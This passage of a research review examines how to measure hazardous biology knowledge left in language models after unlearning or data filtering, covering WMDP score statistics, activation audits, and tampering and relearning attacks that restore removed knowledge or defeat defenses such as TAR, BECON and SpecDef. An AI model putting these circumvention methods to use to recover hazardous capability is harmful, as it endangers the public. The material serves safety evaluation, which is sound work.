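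The 868 remaining questions are a better test, but some can still be guessed from the options alone, because a question was removed only if all three models got it right. According to the published scores, Llama 3.3 answered about 696 questions correctly from the options alone. Only 405 of those were removed, so it would still score about 34% on the rest. The other two models would score about 29% and 27%. The filtered models, which saw the questions as well as the options, also scored about 34%. They are much smaller than the three guessing models and may well be worse at guessing, in which case their score includes a little knowledge, but it could equally well include none.

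For the second set, the evaluators pair the question with each of the four answers separately and calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer, corrected for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. Because the options never appear together, the model can't compare them and pick the longest or the most carefully worded. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, and kept 1,076.

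The filtered models scored at chance level on this set, but it is a harder test. A model might be able to pick the right answer from a list without giving it the highest probability as a reply. Scores on the 868 questions can therefore overstate a model's knowledge, and scores on the 1,076 can understate it.

A low score might also mean that a model is unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that might teach the relevant biology. Both gained only about 2 points on the 868 questions. Much like the FDA's recovery tests, this check makes it less likely that the test missed knowledge the model had.

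### How much can luck hide?

Suppose for a moment that 25% is the right zero for the 868 questions. A model that guesses will not score exactly 25%, because it will be luckier on some sets of questions than on others. The standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.25 × 0.75 / 868) ≈ 0.0147, or 1.47 percentage points

About 95% of the time, the score will fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 2.9 points, of the true rate, so a pure guesser would normally score between 22.1% and 27.9%. The margin is 2.6 points for the set of 1,076 questions. It is nearly 8 points for the 122 private questions used to check WMDP as a proxy, so the agreement found between private and public scores was only rough.

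Applied to this test, the chemists' two thresholds are a critical value of about 27.4% and a detection limit of just under 30%. A model that guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer reaches the detection limit if it knows the answers to about 6% of the questions, or some 55 of them. The test will often fail to detect less knowledge than that.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the zero point is known exactly. When the three models guessed from the options alone, their scores on these questions ranged from about 27% to 34%, a wider spread than luck would explain. *The edge of reason* warns that chemists can severely underestimate a detection limit if they calculate it from the noise within one day when readings vary more from day to day. A benchmark's detection limit can be underestimated in the same way if uncertainty about its zero point is ignored.

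Other tests count how often a model gives a hazardous answer, and the best possible result is never. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no hazardous answers in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials this probability falls to 5% when p is about 1%:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A model that gives no hazardous answers in 300 trials could therefore still have a hazardous answer rate of one in a hundred. Someone who made 300 similar attempts against a model with that rate would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The highest rate compatible with n clean trials is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials.

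The trials must also be independent. Asking a model the same question 300 times gives a good estimate for that question but almost no information about others. Asking 300 rewordings of one question is only a little better.

Most importantly, these margins apply only to questions and prompts like the ones in the sample. An attacker has no reason to pick questions at random from the pool that WMDP's experts chose, and can keep trying different wordings. Statistics about an average question can't rule out that one of them will work.

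As with leak rates, an average score can also hide knowledge concentrated in one topic. PIC/S notes that rinsing a large piece of equipment averages the residue, so the rinse water will not reveal one dirty patch. It generally prefers swabs, taken from the hardest places to clean as well as from representative ones. The 868 biology questions in WMDP cover six topics, or about 145 questions each if evenly divided. Suppose a model could answer a quarter of the questions on one topic and guessed on all the rest. Those 36 or so answers would be too few to show up reliably in the overall score. But the model would score about 44% on that topic, with a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so separate scores for each topic would reveal the remaining knowledge.

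### A model that never saw the data

Researchers can measure the baseline for zero capability, rather than assume it, by training a second model from scratch without the unwanted data. This is practical for small image classifiers but rarely for large language models.

The measured zero, meaning the score of a model never trained on the removed data, can be far from chance. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) tried to make a classifier unlearn half the pictures in one category of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. A classifier trained without those pictures still labeled about 90% of them correctly, because it had seen others of the same kind. Random guessing would have scored 10%, so that score from an unlearned classifier would have been a sign of damage rather than perfect removal.

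Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical certificate that compares them with this kind of retraining. Training involves randomness, so both unlearning and retraining can produce many different models. Let M be the unlearned model and A the retrained one. The certificate requires that, for every set T of possible models,

Pr[M ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A ∈ T] + δ

and that the same holds with M and A exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce every model with the same probability. (This is the privacy researchers' ε, not a tolerance for hazardous answers.)

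The guarantee does not extend neatly to altered inputs. Hsu and colleagues changed the forgotten pictures very slightly and calculated

r = Pr[unlearned model labels the altered picture correctly] / Pr[retrained model does]

An unlearned model has residual knowledge of a picture when r is above 1, meaning that it recognizes altered versions of the picture more often than a model that never saw it. The researchers estimated r using 100 noisy copies of each picture. On CIFAR-10, they found residual knowledge for more than 7% of the forgotten pictures after changes too small for a person to notice.

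One method, further training on the retained pictures alone, left r about as high as before unlearning. Two aggressive methods pushed it below 1 even for unaltered pictures, but their accuracy on new pictures was 86% and 89%, compared with about 93% for the retrained model. In a smaller experiment, a method that Hsu and colleagues list as certified came close to the retrained model on the usual measures, but its r stayed above 1. Another certified method, which adds noise during training, did better. A certificate therefore doesn't rule out this kind of residue, although some certified methods leave little of it.

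The paper's experiments are more convincing than its proof that some disagreement between the two models is "inevitable" when inputs have many dimensions, as pictures do. In such spaces, almost every point lies close to the edge of any large region, so a small change to a picture can move it from a region where the models agree into one where they don't. But the probability that the proof guarantees is at most about 2δ / (1 − e^−ε), which is about 3 in 100,000 when ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000. The proof also assumes that the two models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs.

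Hsu and colleagues leave open whether their work extends to text. There, the nearest equivalent of a slightly altered picture is probably a reworded question, and a benchmark that words each question in only one way would miss knowledge that the model reveals only under another wording.

### Looking inside the model

The FDA compares testing rinse water to judging whether a pot is clean by looking at the water instead of the pot. Benchmark scores are like the rinse water because they depend only on the model's output. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, January 2026) presents a way to look for remaining knowledge in a model's internal activations.

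Their audit needs both the original model and the unlearned one. The auditor runs texts through the two models, some of them from the forget set and some not, and records the activations in the last hidden layer. The auditor then trains two simple classifiers, one for each model, to tell from the activations whether a text belongs to the forget set. The training also pushes the two classifiers to agree. Whatever they can predict while agreeing must be information that both models share, and Goel and colleagues call this shared information residual knowledge. Information found only in the original model counts as erased. In symbols,

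information in the original model = erased + residual

information in the unlearned model = newly added + residual

The unit is the bit, and a yes-or-no label such as "in the forget set" carries at most one bit of information. The table gives results for TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, on three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Erased, Llama | Residual, Llama | Residual, Gemma | Residual, Qwen |
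|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Retrained without the data | – | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, and gradient difference adds a term that protects the retain set. NPO and its variant SimNPO train the model to treat the forget set as answers to avoid. All five methods left far more knowledge of the forget set than the retrained model had. The retrained model gives this test a measured zero that is very close to a true zero.

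The audit also detected differences that a test of outputs had missed. On Gemma, NPO and SimNPO both scored 0.73 for "forget quality", a common measure of how closely an unlearned model's outputs match those of a retrained one. But NPO left 0.23 bits of residual knowledge, while SimNPO left 0.13.

Some of the individual estimates must be inaccurate. Erased and residual information should add up to the information in the original model, which doesn't depend on the unlearning method applied later. For Llama, however, the sum rises from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 bits for RMU. The ranking of the methods is the same for all three models and is probably more reliable.

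Residue can also vary widely within a single model. The classifiers give each text a probability of belonging to the forget set. In Llama, unlearning lowered that probability from 0.95 to 0.17 for a question about one invented author's popular book, but only from 0.92 to 0.85 for a question about another author's writing style. Goel and colleagues suggest that a developer could use such signals to make the model decline the questions where most residue remains. Doing so with RMU on Llama raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered general usefulness only slightly, from 0.51 to 0.49.

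Residual knowledge correlated with the success of two kinds of attack on unlearned models. The correlation was 0.60 to 0.71, depending on the model, for attacks that train the model further on harmless examples, and 0.45 to 0.56 for attacks that alter its internal activations. A standard privacy test did worse in every case, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.51. Residual knowledge is therefore a useful warning sign, but if these are ordinary correlations (the paper also describes them as regression coefficients), it accounts for only about a fifth to a half of the variation in attack success.

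The audit's estimate is a lower bound, because simple classifiers may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. A high value is therefore good evidence that something remains. A good deal may also remain when the value is near zero, although Goel and colleagues suggest that such a value could certify successful unlearning. RMU's low values therefore don't show whether it removes knowledge or hides it.

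A more basic obstacle is that the audit measures whether a model can still tell the forget set from other text. This suits privacy requests better than hazardous knowledge, because a model can pass the audit and still know the subject. The audit would also probably show plenty of residual knowledge in a model that had never learned anything hazardous if the forget set were virology papers and the retain set were Wikipedia articles, because these differ in subject and any competent model can tell them apart. This is less of a problem with TOFU, whose invented authors resemble one another, so a model that never trained on the forgotten ones has little to distinguish them by.

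## How much removed knowledge returns when someone tries to recover it?

Benchmarks can miss knowledge that remains in a model, and so can audits of its activations. Evaluators can also try to recover the knowledge and measure how much returns. This is called elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most capability a model has by prompting it or changing it.

An evaluator who uses only prompts can show that a model has a capability but can't show that it lacks one. If A is the set of prompts that the evaluator tried, then

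best score with any prompt in A ≤ best score with any prompt at all

More prompts can only raise the left side, so the test gives a lower bound on what the model can do. Nobody can close the gap by trying every prompt, because there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) than particles in the known universe (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*).

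The bound is even looser for an open-weight model, because an attacker can change the model as well as the prompt. The same applies if the weights leak, or if a company lets its customers train the model further. Meta's safety testing before it released the open-weight models Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly did not cover such changes to the model.

Che and colleagues propose testing models under tampering, meaning changes to the weights or activations, even if users will only be able to enter prompts. They borrow the principle from engineering, where a building has to withstand several times its expected load.

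### Testing a model by altering it

The team used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from one open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one published by another group, for a total of 65. They then tested each version against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP's biology questions for the best version from each method.

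| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| Representation noising (RepNoise) | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
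| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 |

Che and colleagues rank the methods before any attack with a single score:

score = (drop in WMDP accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − 25%)

Representation rerouting ranked first with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect removal. The best prompt attack raised the model's WMDP accuracy by only 2 points, so an evaluator who used only prompts would have had good reason to pass it. Tampering, however, raised accuracy by 40 points, which is 91% of what unlearning had removed.

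TAR resisted the attacks far better than the other methods, but its score before them was only 0.09. The model it produced could barely write fluent text, and its score on a test of long answers fell from 0.78 to 0.12. For every method that left the model usable, further training restored more than 30 points of accuracy within 16 steps.

Tampering may also help predict what prompts could do, including prompts that the evaluator hasn't thought of. Che and colleagues tried two kinds of further training on hazardous material or text close to it. The more successful kind did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack whose details only its own staff on the team knew. Further training matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 versions. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering gives a conservative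 estimate, one that usually overstates what a prompt attack will recover.

Milder kinds of tampering, such as further training on harmless text, recovered less knowledge but were better at showing which versions were more vulnerable to prompts. Adding tampering results to prompt results also improved a statistical prediction of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

The estimate isn't a guarantee, since the private attack did better on five versions. The 65 versions are also weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be, because they all come from one base model and the eight for each method are stages of the same training run. Each prompt attack had to work on every question at once, so someone who tailored a prompt to one question might get further. The team repeated the comparison on nine models trained in various ways to refuse or comply with harmful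 requests. Further training again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

### A defense can hold at one setting and fail at the next

Tampering with a model also gives an evaluator only a lower bound on how much knowledge can be recovered, because a different form of tampering might recover more. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested ten earlier defenses against relearning, the recovery of removed knowledge through further training. Most researchers use a single configuration for such tests, but this team tried five values of one training parameter, with three runs at each. They stopped a run once the model answered more than 60% of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

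All ten defenses failed. TAR is the best example of why the variation mattered. It started at 29% and had reached only 31% at the gentlest value when the training budget ran out, but it reached between 61% and 64% at the other four values. An evaluator who tested only the gentlest value would have reported a robust removal, and one could draw the same conclusion from the 36% in the earlier table, although the two studies used slightly different versions of Llama. Even a model from *Deep Ignorance*, which had trained on filtered data, exceeded 60% at the most aggressive value.

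These results show that a capability can be restored, but they are weaker evidence that the knowledge had remained in the model. The unmodified Llama model scored 48% at the start of this test, so it too needed further training to pass 60%. Some of the gain in the other models must therefore be new learning, or perhaps practice with the questions. At the most aggressive value, most of the unlearned models needed two to seven times as many steps as the unmodified one, so unlearning had made the target harder to reach, though not by much.

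### Recovered knowledge or new learning?

In 2024 Deeb and Roger devised a way to distinguish knowledge that retraining recovers from knowledge that it teaches. Suppose a model has unlearned 100 unrelated facts. The evaluator retrains it on 80 of them and then asks about the other 20. If the model now knows those 20, the retraining can't have taught them, so they must have been in the model throughout. Deeb and Roger found that established unlearning methods let at least 88% of the removed knowledge return. This is the best argument for treating relearning as a test of whether information is gone. The test can show that knowledge remains but can't prove that it is gone, since a better method might recover facts that this one doesn't. It also depends on the two groups of facts being unrelated.

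In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same test on biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP and on the dates of twentieth-century events. In their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, RMU cut accuracy on cybersecurity from 57.6% to 28.7%. Relearning brought it back to 54.6%, although that training had not covered the test questions.

They also offer an explanation. A model's activations on the forget set vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. Unlearning mostly changes the shared directions. Further training on related text pushes along the same directions and so undoes the change. In a simplified, linear model of the network, the share of the change that relearning reverses along one direction is

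recovered share ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the amount of further training, and c is a constant. By the time training has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it will have reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed an addition to existing methods, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which steers the change into the low-variance directions. They added it to the strongest existing combination they had, MLP Breaking with CIR. (CIR also filters out shared directions, but at a different stage of the calculation.)

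To judge the addition fairly, they compared versions that had forgotten equally well. The usual measure is the rise in accuracy during relearning, but a model that starts lower has more room to rise. The results, as the average probability given to the right answer, were these:

| Questions | Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Existing combination | 23.6% | 38.9% |
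| Cybersecurity | With MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | Existing combination | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | With MCU | 22.8% | 25.4% |

A test before relearning would have shown no difference between the methods. In the main experiment, the score on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell only slightly, from 65.1% to about 64.6% with MCU. Adding MCU also reduced the rise after relearning on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, for all three sets of questions.

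However, the differences rest on few questions. The held-out part is a fifth of the total, about 29 questions in biology and 41 in cybersecurity, so the 4-point gap in biology is little more than one question. In the full results for cybersecurity, combining MLP Breaking and CIR with an older technique called sharpness-aware minimization left 28.5% after relearning, compared with 31.6% with MCU. MCU did better in biology and on the dates.

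In a harder test, the attacker also had the original model and could target the changed activations directly. After this attack, cybersecurity accuracy in the model unlearned with gradient ascent, one of the simplest methods, returned to 58.6%, slightly above the original. With MCU, cybersecurity accuracy stayed at 28.7% and biology accuracy at 28.0%. An attacker who had the original model would not need to repair the unlearned one, so this is best read as a stress test. Xiao and colleagues did not test MCU against prompt attacks or against compression of the model's weights, which can also revive unlearned knowledge.

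### Why a model may give little back

A small rise in hazardous capability after relearning can result from successful removal or from less welcome causes. TRIAGE, Ataee and Triantafillou's evaluation framework, helps identify those other causes. It measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each of its parameters, and the percentage by which unlearning changes this pattern of sensitivity. It compares the change across hazardous text, related harmless text and Wikipedia.

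Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to four language models. They also gave 11 of the unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same modest amount of further training and measured how much accuracy returned on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

| What unlearning did to the model | Methods | Accuracy regained, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
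| Changed it on hazardous text, with little effect on Wikipedia text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Damaged it everywhere | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 |

Three of the 11 methods had removed nothing, so there was no lost accuracy to regain. Three more damaged the model too badly for it to recover. Ranking the methods by least accuracy regained would therefore put these six failures at the top.

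Among the five methods in the middle row, RMU and its variant Adaptive-RMU looked best before the recovery attempts because they had cut accuracy on the hazardous questions by 48% and 54% of its original level, compared with 32% or less for the others. Models treated with these two methods also regained the most accuracy, 27.4 and 30.2 percentage points. The badly damaged models had fallen to chance by losing 55% to 59% of their original accuracy, which implies an original score of nearly 60%. If so, the RMU and Adaptive-RMU models regained almost all the accuracy they had lost.

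Across the 11 versions, those whose internal responses to hazardous text had changed more tended to regain more knowledge, so a large internal change did not indicate durable removal. The rank correlation was 0.65, a rough figure given so few versions. Ataee and Triantafillou used a single, deliberately low-resource attack and say that a stronger one would recover more from every version. They claim only that the ranking of the versions is informative. It may not carry over to other models, because the same method can behave very differently on each. For instance, RMU hardly changed Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested.

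A model can also regain little because a defense is working, as in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026). Their method, BECON, changes a model so that each step of training on harmful material achieves very little. They combined it with NPO on Zephyr-7B and then tried to restore the biology knowledge.

Both versions began at 26% on WMDP. After a short period of relearning, the version with NPO alone reached 51%, while the version with BECON stayed at 26%. With more relearning material, NPO alone rose to 63%, close to Zephyr's score before any unlearning in the original RMU experiments, and the version with BECON rose to 36%.

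This is a large difference, but it comes from one model, one field and one rival method, NPO, which earlier tests had shown to be fragile. A fair comparison would include the methods that resist relearning best, such as the combinations with CIR. The final 36% also shows that the protection weakened as the attack grew.

### Can a removal survive any amount of effort?

Nguyen and colleagues tested this weakening further by training Llama-2-7B to comply with harmful requests. The model with BECON gave harmful answers to 1% of test prompts after the shortest training, 27% after an intermediate length, and 52.5% after the longest. Two rival defenses, TAR and RepNoise, ended at 55% and 56%, though RepNoise did better than BECON at the intermediate length, at 16%. Nguyen and colleagues say that their method slows harmful training but does not prevent it.

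The theory behind such defenses supports the same conclusion. Training lowers a model's error in steps, and the more sharply the error curves, the smaller those steps must be. A defender can therefore slow an attacker by making the error curve more sharply. Rosati and colleagues built such a defense, SpecDef, which leaves the model's answers almost unchanged. When they tried to retrain a protected model at the usual step sizes, its WMDP accuracy stayed at or below about 20% and its language ability broke down. They count this as a success because the attacker ends up with a useless model.

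They then proved that an expert attacker can get around it. Let M be the largest stretching factor in the model's weights, which the defender has inflated to slow training down. An attacker willing to train a model about k times as large can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

If M is 10,000, doubling the size of the model brings it down to 100. If the defender raises M a hundredfold, to a million, the attacker can still bring it down to 100 by tripling the model's original size. Each further hundredfold increase in M can be offset by adding the original size once more. The proof covers a broad class of defenses that work by slowing training, under standard assumptions about the network. It leaves open whether another kind of defense could do better.

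A general objection to relearning tests is that an attacker can always put in more effort than the test allowed. With enough data and computing power, an attacker could train a new model from scratch, and Rosati and colleagues exclude such attackers from their analysis. No removal could pass a test that allowed unlimited effort, and failing it would not show that knowledge remained, because a model that had never contained the knowledge would also fail.

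The held-out test answers part of the objection. Extra training on 80 facts doesn't teach the other 20, however long it lasts, so a failure still means that the model had kept something. Xiao and colleagues also argue that changes along the low-variance directions would survive even unlimited training on related text, because the effects of that text along those directions average out to zero. Their formula alone implies that training eventually reverses every change, so their claim depends on this averaging argument, which they have tested only up to a limited amount of training.

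A hazardous capability is equally useful to an attacker whether it was recovered or learned afresh. Safety therefore depends on the resources an attacker needs to obtain the capability from this model, and on whether that is appreciably less than they would need without the model. Relearning tests with a stated budget can measure the resources needed with the model, but they can't establish a single threshold beyond which knowledge counts as gone.

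### What this means for a pass mark

Three of the unlearned models described above scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions. After further training, the model unlearned with representation rerouting reached 66%, the one with NPO 63%, and the one with NPO and BECON 36%. The base models and the attacks differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. If the acceptance limit had been 30%, for example, all three models would have passed before the further training and none would have passed after it.

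A score therefore means little unless the developer also states what recovery effort the removal withstood, including the kinds of attack, the range of training configurations and the amount of relearning material. The developer also has to report the model's general ability, because a model with broad damage would otherwise be mistaken for one that had lost only the hazardous knowledge. The rule by Xu and colleagues already ties a pass to the attacks that evaluators test, but it doesn't specify how strong those attacks should be.

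Toxicologists can similarly interpret a NOAEL (no-observed-adverse-effect level) only alongside the doses tested and the length of the study. They use adjustment factors to allow for what the study could have missed. How strict a limit on remaining capability should be depends partly on whether evaluators should leave a comparable safety margin for weak elicitation.

How much recovery effort a removal should withstand also depends on who can access the model. Rosati and colleagues distinguish between preventing accidental misuse, where slowing people down may be enough, and stopping a determined attacker, where it may not be. If users can only send prompts, a removal that fails under heavy retraining might still be adequate, as long as the weights stay secret. A developer who publishes the weights can't withdraw them when someone finds an easier attack, so the removal should also withstand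 methods that nobody had tried at the time of release.

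## Does keeping the knowledge out of training leave less behind?

Unlearned models often regain hazardous knowledge quickly because unlearning leaves some of it in the model. Adding that knowledge to a model trained on filtered data should be harder, since an attacker would have to teach it the subject from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, which they posted in August 2025 and published in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

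### Training without the hazardous text

The team trained several language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Most of this was general web text, and the last 50 billion tokens included more specialist and high-quality material.

The filter had two stages. In the first, another language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a simple search flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. In the second, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and cleared the harmless ones. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

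The strong filter skipped the second-stage classifier and removed every document the first stage flagged. This was 8.42% of documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in the final part. The weak filter did the same in the main part but used the classifier in the final part, where it removed 4.96%. The two filters therefore differed only in the last eleventh of the training text.

Both filters threw out a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when the classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology, on MMLU or on tests of common sense and reading. They caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

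For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This defense trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes hazardous material. They also tried a version of circuit breaking strengthened with adversarial training. Before any tampering, these defenses performed about as well as filtering. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the corrected multiple-choice questions, and filtering gave slightly lower scores when the models had to rate each answer separately.

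When the team trained the models further on hazardous biology, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training defenses withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This result is more informative because Wikipedia text can bring back knowledge that a model is suppressing but teaches very little about biological weapons. The unchanged scores are therefore good evidence that the filtered models had little to bring back.

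O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by adding documents containing false biology to the training data, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later. They found no convincing benefit, and training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about the style of biology to guess better.

Is resistance to 300 million tokens enough? That is only about 0.06% of the text the models originally trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that it isn't very much. Someone who can run 100 steps of training can usually run several thousand. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. (They assume that the 17 hours reported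 for the attacks covered all four training runs. If each run took that long, the cost would be about $170, which hardly changes the point.)

The estimate leaves out the cost of suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think this may be the real obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous text could be even harder to assemble. Tests by Rosati and colleagues showed that the attacker's choice of training configuration also matters.

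### What a filtered model can do with a document

A more basic weakness of filtering is that it removes facts from a model but not the ability to read. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when given the abstracts.

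Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. But no defense the team tested, including this one, worked when they first trained the models further and then supplied the abstracts.

A filtered model could easily meet a limit that counts only what it has stored, and still answer the hazardous questions once someone pasted in the right paper. In a drug factory, the residue on the equipment is the only source of the previous product, so limiting the residue also limits what the patient swallows. But a model's user can add more hazardous material at any time. A useful limit would therefore have to apply to the model together with the documents and search tools its users can give it, and evaluators would have to test them together.

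O'Brien and colleagues partly defend filtering by arguing that someone who can find the right paper for the model could also read it, so the model may add little. This is reasonable if the model only repeats the abstract, but less so if it can explain the paper to a novice or combine it with twenty others. They also point out that a company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is serving trusted users.

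### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

A filter can also miss hazardous documents, and the model then learns from them. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published selective gradient masking (SGTM), a method designed to reduce the effect of such mistakes. The model trains on all the data, but developers steer the hazardous knowledge into a small part of the network and then delete that part.

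Developers reserve a few of the network's components for the unwanted subject before training starts. Text labeled as belonging to that subject can change only the reserved components. For some of the text labeled harmless, the developers switch off the reserved components so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network in the usual way. After training, the developers set the reserved components to zero.

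Unlabeled hazardous text also affects mainly the reserved components, because they have already specialized in the subject. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

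Their more realistic experiment removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. It compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed articles classed as biology, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

A model this small can't answer WMDP questions well enough to give useful scores. Shilov and colleagues therefore measured its loss, which is lower the better the model predicts a text. Differences in loss are hard to interpret, because a drop from 10 to 9 takes far less training than a drop from 3 to 2. They converted each loss into the amount of training that an unfiltered model would need to reach it. To do this, they trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve

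ℓ = α × C^(−β)

where ℓ is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and α and β are constants. Solving for C gives the equivalent compute of any model with loss ℓ:

C_eq = (α / ℓ)^(1/β)

penalty = 1 − C_eq / C_full

C_full is the compute for a full, unfiltered training run. A 95% penalty on biology means that the filtered model is only as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of C_full.

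| Kind of knowledge | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (to be removed) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology and did much less damage to neighboring subjects than the strict filter. It had a 5% penalty on general knowledge (the paper also gives this as 6%). Both filters had negative penalties on general knowledge, meaning they improved it, because the filtered models trained on more text about other subjects in place of the removed biology.

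This measure suits a limit on residual capability better than a benchmark score does, because it has a meaningful unit and can distinguish models even when all of them would score at chance. But nobody has shown how training compute relates to danger, so 1% of the compute can't be read as 1% of the danger. The 99% figure is also less certain than it looks. If compute grew with model size as the paper describes, the smallest model used to fit the curve had nearly 2% of the largest one's compute, so a 99% penalty lies just outside the measured range.

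SGTM and filtering were about equally hard to undo. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model's loss, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. The original dataset had 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7%, or about 137 million, were biology. The SGTM model therefore had to be trained on roughly two-thirds as much biology as the dataset contained, which looks much more like learning the subject than recovering it. However, some of SGTM's resistance may come from being a slightly weaker model. In the later stages, it relearned at the same rate as a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early so that its general knowledge was equally poor.

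Developers have to use SGTM from the start of training. When *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* applied its masking rule to a model that had already finished training, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the deletion, because the rule does not remove knowledge already stored in the other parameters.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea by giving each sensitive subject its own removable module. A developer can then offer several versions of one model, such as one with virology for vetted researchers and one without it for the public. They also measured what remains as equivalent training, and found that this measure can stay well above zero even when removal is perfect. They trained models on children's stories with some topics left out. A model that had never trained on stories about deadlines predicted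 them as well as an unfiltered model did 65% of the way through training, presumably because other stories had taught it most of what it needed. A limit based on equivalent training would therefore need a measured zero point for each subject, as WMDP scores do.

### Filtering tokens

A document filter must keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained a classifier to mark medical words and phrases. In one version of the method, the model sees the marked tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the stronger version, a placeholder replaces the marked tokens.

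For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to biology knowledge than document filtering did. The largest model trained on token-filtered data, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and its scores outside biology and medicine were not noticeably worse.

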